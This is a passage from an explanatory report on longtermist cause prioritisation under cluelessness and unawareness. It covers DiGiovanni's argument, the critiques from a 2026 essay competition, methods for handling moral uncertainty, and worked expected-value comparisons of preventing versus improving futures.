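The same slip seems to affect the result for weak cluelessness. The preprint considers futures ranging evenly from entirely good to entirely bad, and calculates how likely the good half must be for biological work to beat the charities on four of the six estimates. It reports 50.1%, which would make the case for prevention very hard to overturn. With the 1% reduction, the figure is about 81%. An optimist could still easily accept that, but many of the people discussed in this report would not.

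The threshold is also lower if more people will ever live. If the future held a hundred times as many years of life, a probability of about 50.3% would be enough, so a person who expects an enormous future needs only a slight reason for optimism.

Both results concern extinction, where C is zero and only K is uncertain, and they don't carry over to every catastrophe. Someone who has no idea whether an ordinary future would be good can still be sure that a permanent regime of torture would be bad. For this reason, *Axiological Cluelessness* treats astronomical suffering as an exception and says that preventing it would be enormously valuable even under the strong form.

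### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) makes a more radical argument in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*. DiGiovanni rejects even the assumption that our ignorance is balanced, and argues that we can't compare the total consequences of our actions well enough to prefer one action over another. The post is part of the series *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*.

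He uses "unawareness" to mean that we can describe many possible outcomes only vaguely and have never thought of others at all. "AI takes over", for instance, covers futures that differ greatly in value. Any single exact value for such an outcome would be arbitrary, so we should use a range. We may then prefer one action to another only if it is better on every reasonable way of filling in the details.

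In the three-case example, suppose you can only say that the chance of a loss is between 10% and 40%, with the chance of equal futures still at 50%. The expected value of prevention then ranges from +5 to −2.5. DiGiovanni would say you should suspend judgement rather than take the middle of the range, because nothing in your evidence favours the middle.

He argues that once we discover a possibility we had missed, we can no longer assume that the rest cancel out just because we don't know which way they point, since the discovery is evidence about what else we may have missed. People who try to improve the distant future have often found considerations that reversed their conclusions. The arguments about farmed and wild animals, for example, could change someone's mind about extinction several times. It would be surprising if we had already found the last such consideration.

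DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026), a shorter restatement, says that honesty and compassion can still guide us because they don't depend on adding up all the consequences of an act. In his view, only impartial concern for total consequences gives no guidance, so he does not conclude that nothing matters.

One objection is that we never know all the consequences of our actions, yet we make sensible decisions every day. DiGiovanni answers that in everyday life we understand how our actions work or have a record of success in similar cases, and that we have neither for the distant future. Jim Buhler's *The Train to Arbitraryland* suggests testing this by starting with a button that would certainly cause a catastrophe, where the right choice seems clear, and adding real-life complications one at a time. We may reach an ordinary decision before the preference becomes arbitrary.

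In August 2026, an online forum held a competition for the best criticism of the argument and received 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). Elliott Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* won first prize. It accepts DiGiovanni's demand for unanimity but argues that we should still prefer some actions to others.

Suppose we have three policies and two reasonable ways to estimate their consequences. The first policy is worth 2 on both estimates. The second is worth 10 on the first estimate and −4 on the second, and the third is worth −4 on the first and 10 on the second. No policy beats another on both estimates, so DiGiovanni would say we can't compare them. But if we toss a coin to choose between the second and third policies, the expected value is 3 on both estimates. This is better than the first policy's 2, so we can reject the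 first policy.

One of the judges, Jesse Clifton, admired this argument but was not persuaded that it helps much in practice. A policy that passes Thornley's test may be the best on one estimate and terrible on another. He also doubted that we can tell which real policies would pass, and he doubted that we must prefer tossing a coin.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, criticises the demand for unanimity. Under this demand, we should prefer an action if estimates of its value range from 0.1 to 5, but suspend judgement if they range from −0.1 to 5. It is odd that such a small change makes so much difference. He proposes degrees of preference instead. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two actions' ranges by half the sum of their widths. If doing nothing is worth exactly 0, the two actions above score 1.04 and 0.96. Preventing the war, with its range of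 −2.5 to +5, scores 0.33, so we would have a weak reason to prevent it.

This seems more useful than Thornley's reply for replacement claims, because most of us can say that some ranges lean one way. Clifton objects that the ends of the ranges are themselves hopelessly vague, and a small shift in them can change the score a lot. The three judges, including DiGiovanni, said no essay had significantly changed their minds, and they did not award a further prize of up to $50,000.

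Another possibility, called bracketing, is to set aside the effects we are clueless about and act on the rest. In one version, which won the other second prize, we consider whether each action would be better or worse for each person, and ignore anyone for whom we can't tell. Preventing a war would clearly be better for the people it would kill, but we can't tell how prevention would affect most people born a thousand years later. This seems to favour prevention for the sake of people alive now. DiGiovanni finds the approach promising but doubts that it will settle real choices, because even a donation to prevent malaria would probably be good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

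### When moral views disagree about the sign

Some of our uncertainty would remain even if we knew exactly how both futures would go. Suppose you assign a probability of 50% to the total view, 20% to a person-affecting view and 30% to a downside-focused view, and two policies have the following values under each view.

| Policy | Total view | Person-affecting view | Downside-focused view |
|---|---|---|---|
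| Prevent extinction | +10 | +5 | −10 |
| Prevent a permanent cruel regime | +6 | +1 | +6 |

If you follow the view you find most probable, your decision can depend on how you divide up the views. You find the total view most probable, so you would prevent extinction. But if you divide it into two versions and give each 25%, the downside-focused view becomes the most probable. You would then have to oppose preventing extinction, although you have not changed your mind about anything important.

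Alternatively, you could average the values, weighted by how probable you find each view. Preventing extinction is then worth 5 + 1 − 3 = 3, and preventing the regime is worth 5. But the views may not share a scale, and there is no agreed way to compare units of value between them. If everything matters three times as much on the downside-focused view as the table suggests, preventing extinction is worth 5 + 1 − 9 = −3.

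A third method is to imagine a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to its probability. In a vote on extinction alone, prevention would win by 70 to 30. If the delegates can bargain, the minority might accept this in return for more spending on preventing cruel regimes, which the majority also wants. The vote requires no common scale, but the outcome of bargaining depends on what happens if the delegates fail to agree.

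When views disagree about whether an action is good or bad, the answer can therefore depend on the method you choose. The method matters much less for the second policy, which all three views favour. Similarly, in the forum post on option value, Gloor thinks that people who value creating happiness should care about improving the surviving future at least as much as about preventing extinction. He also thinks improving it is the safer choice for anyone unsure about population ethics.

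We might also be unsure whether to judge actions by their total consequences. A reader of Thornley's essay thought it odd to let impartial calculations dominate when reasonable estimates disagree so sharply, especially if ordinary morality clearly favours one action. In the war case, the less we trust our estimates of the distant future, the more the victims' claim to our help should count.

### Choosing what to work on

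Someone who wants to help can try to prevent the catastrophe, improve the future without it, or improve the future after it. Suppose, as at the start of this section, that the risk of war is 10% and the expected difference between the futures is 2.5. These are the long-run gains from three projects that might cost the same.

| Project | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the risk of war from 10% to 9% | 0.01 × 2.5 | 0.025 |
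| Make the saved future better by 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Make the post-catastrophe future better by 0.5 | 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.05 |

On these figures, improving the saved future is best in the long run. If the expected difference were 25, cutting the risk would gain 0.25 and be best by far. We would also have to count the lives each project saves in the near future, which will usually favour prevention.

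*The Future Might Not Be So Great* distinguishes risks to how many individuals will exist from risks to how well they will live. It suggests that people who are less optimistic about the future should shift some effort from the first to the second, for example by extending moral concern to more kinds of beings. In a *Discussion Thread* (2025) on the same choice, Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that much real work affects both. He thought work on AI catastrophes was almost entirely about the quality of the future, since some kind of civilisation would survive even if every human died.

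A project that does both is especially attractive to someone who doubts their estimates. An agreement that builds trust between rival governments could make war less likely, make the peaceful future freer, and leave people better able to cooperate if war came anyway. It would have some value in any of the three cases, unless cooperation helped the governments to oppress people together.

Perhaps the most common error in making these choices is to assume that two futures are equally good because we don't know which is better. Someone who can't compare K and C has no more reason to believe that prevention gains nothing than that it gains 15 units or loses 10. People also tend to doubt only one side. For instance, they may dismiss the happiness of future generations as speculation and then rely on equally speculative claims about future suffering.

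We can also easily use the wrong figures. The future that a particular project would save may differ in value from the average future, as in Trammell's example of a violent world. And comparing the sizes of two problems, as MacAskill does with survival and flourishing, is not enough to decide which one to work on.

The most dangerous error is to infer that causing a catastrophe would be good if preventing one has a negative expected value. In the three-case example, if the chance of a loss is 35% and the chance of a gain is 15%, prevention has an expected value of −1.25. That might be a reason to spend money on something else. But a person who started the war for that reason would be killing 50 million people because of a guess, and if the guess were wrong by more than five percentage points, prevention would have had a positive expected value.
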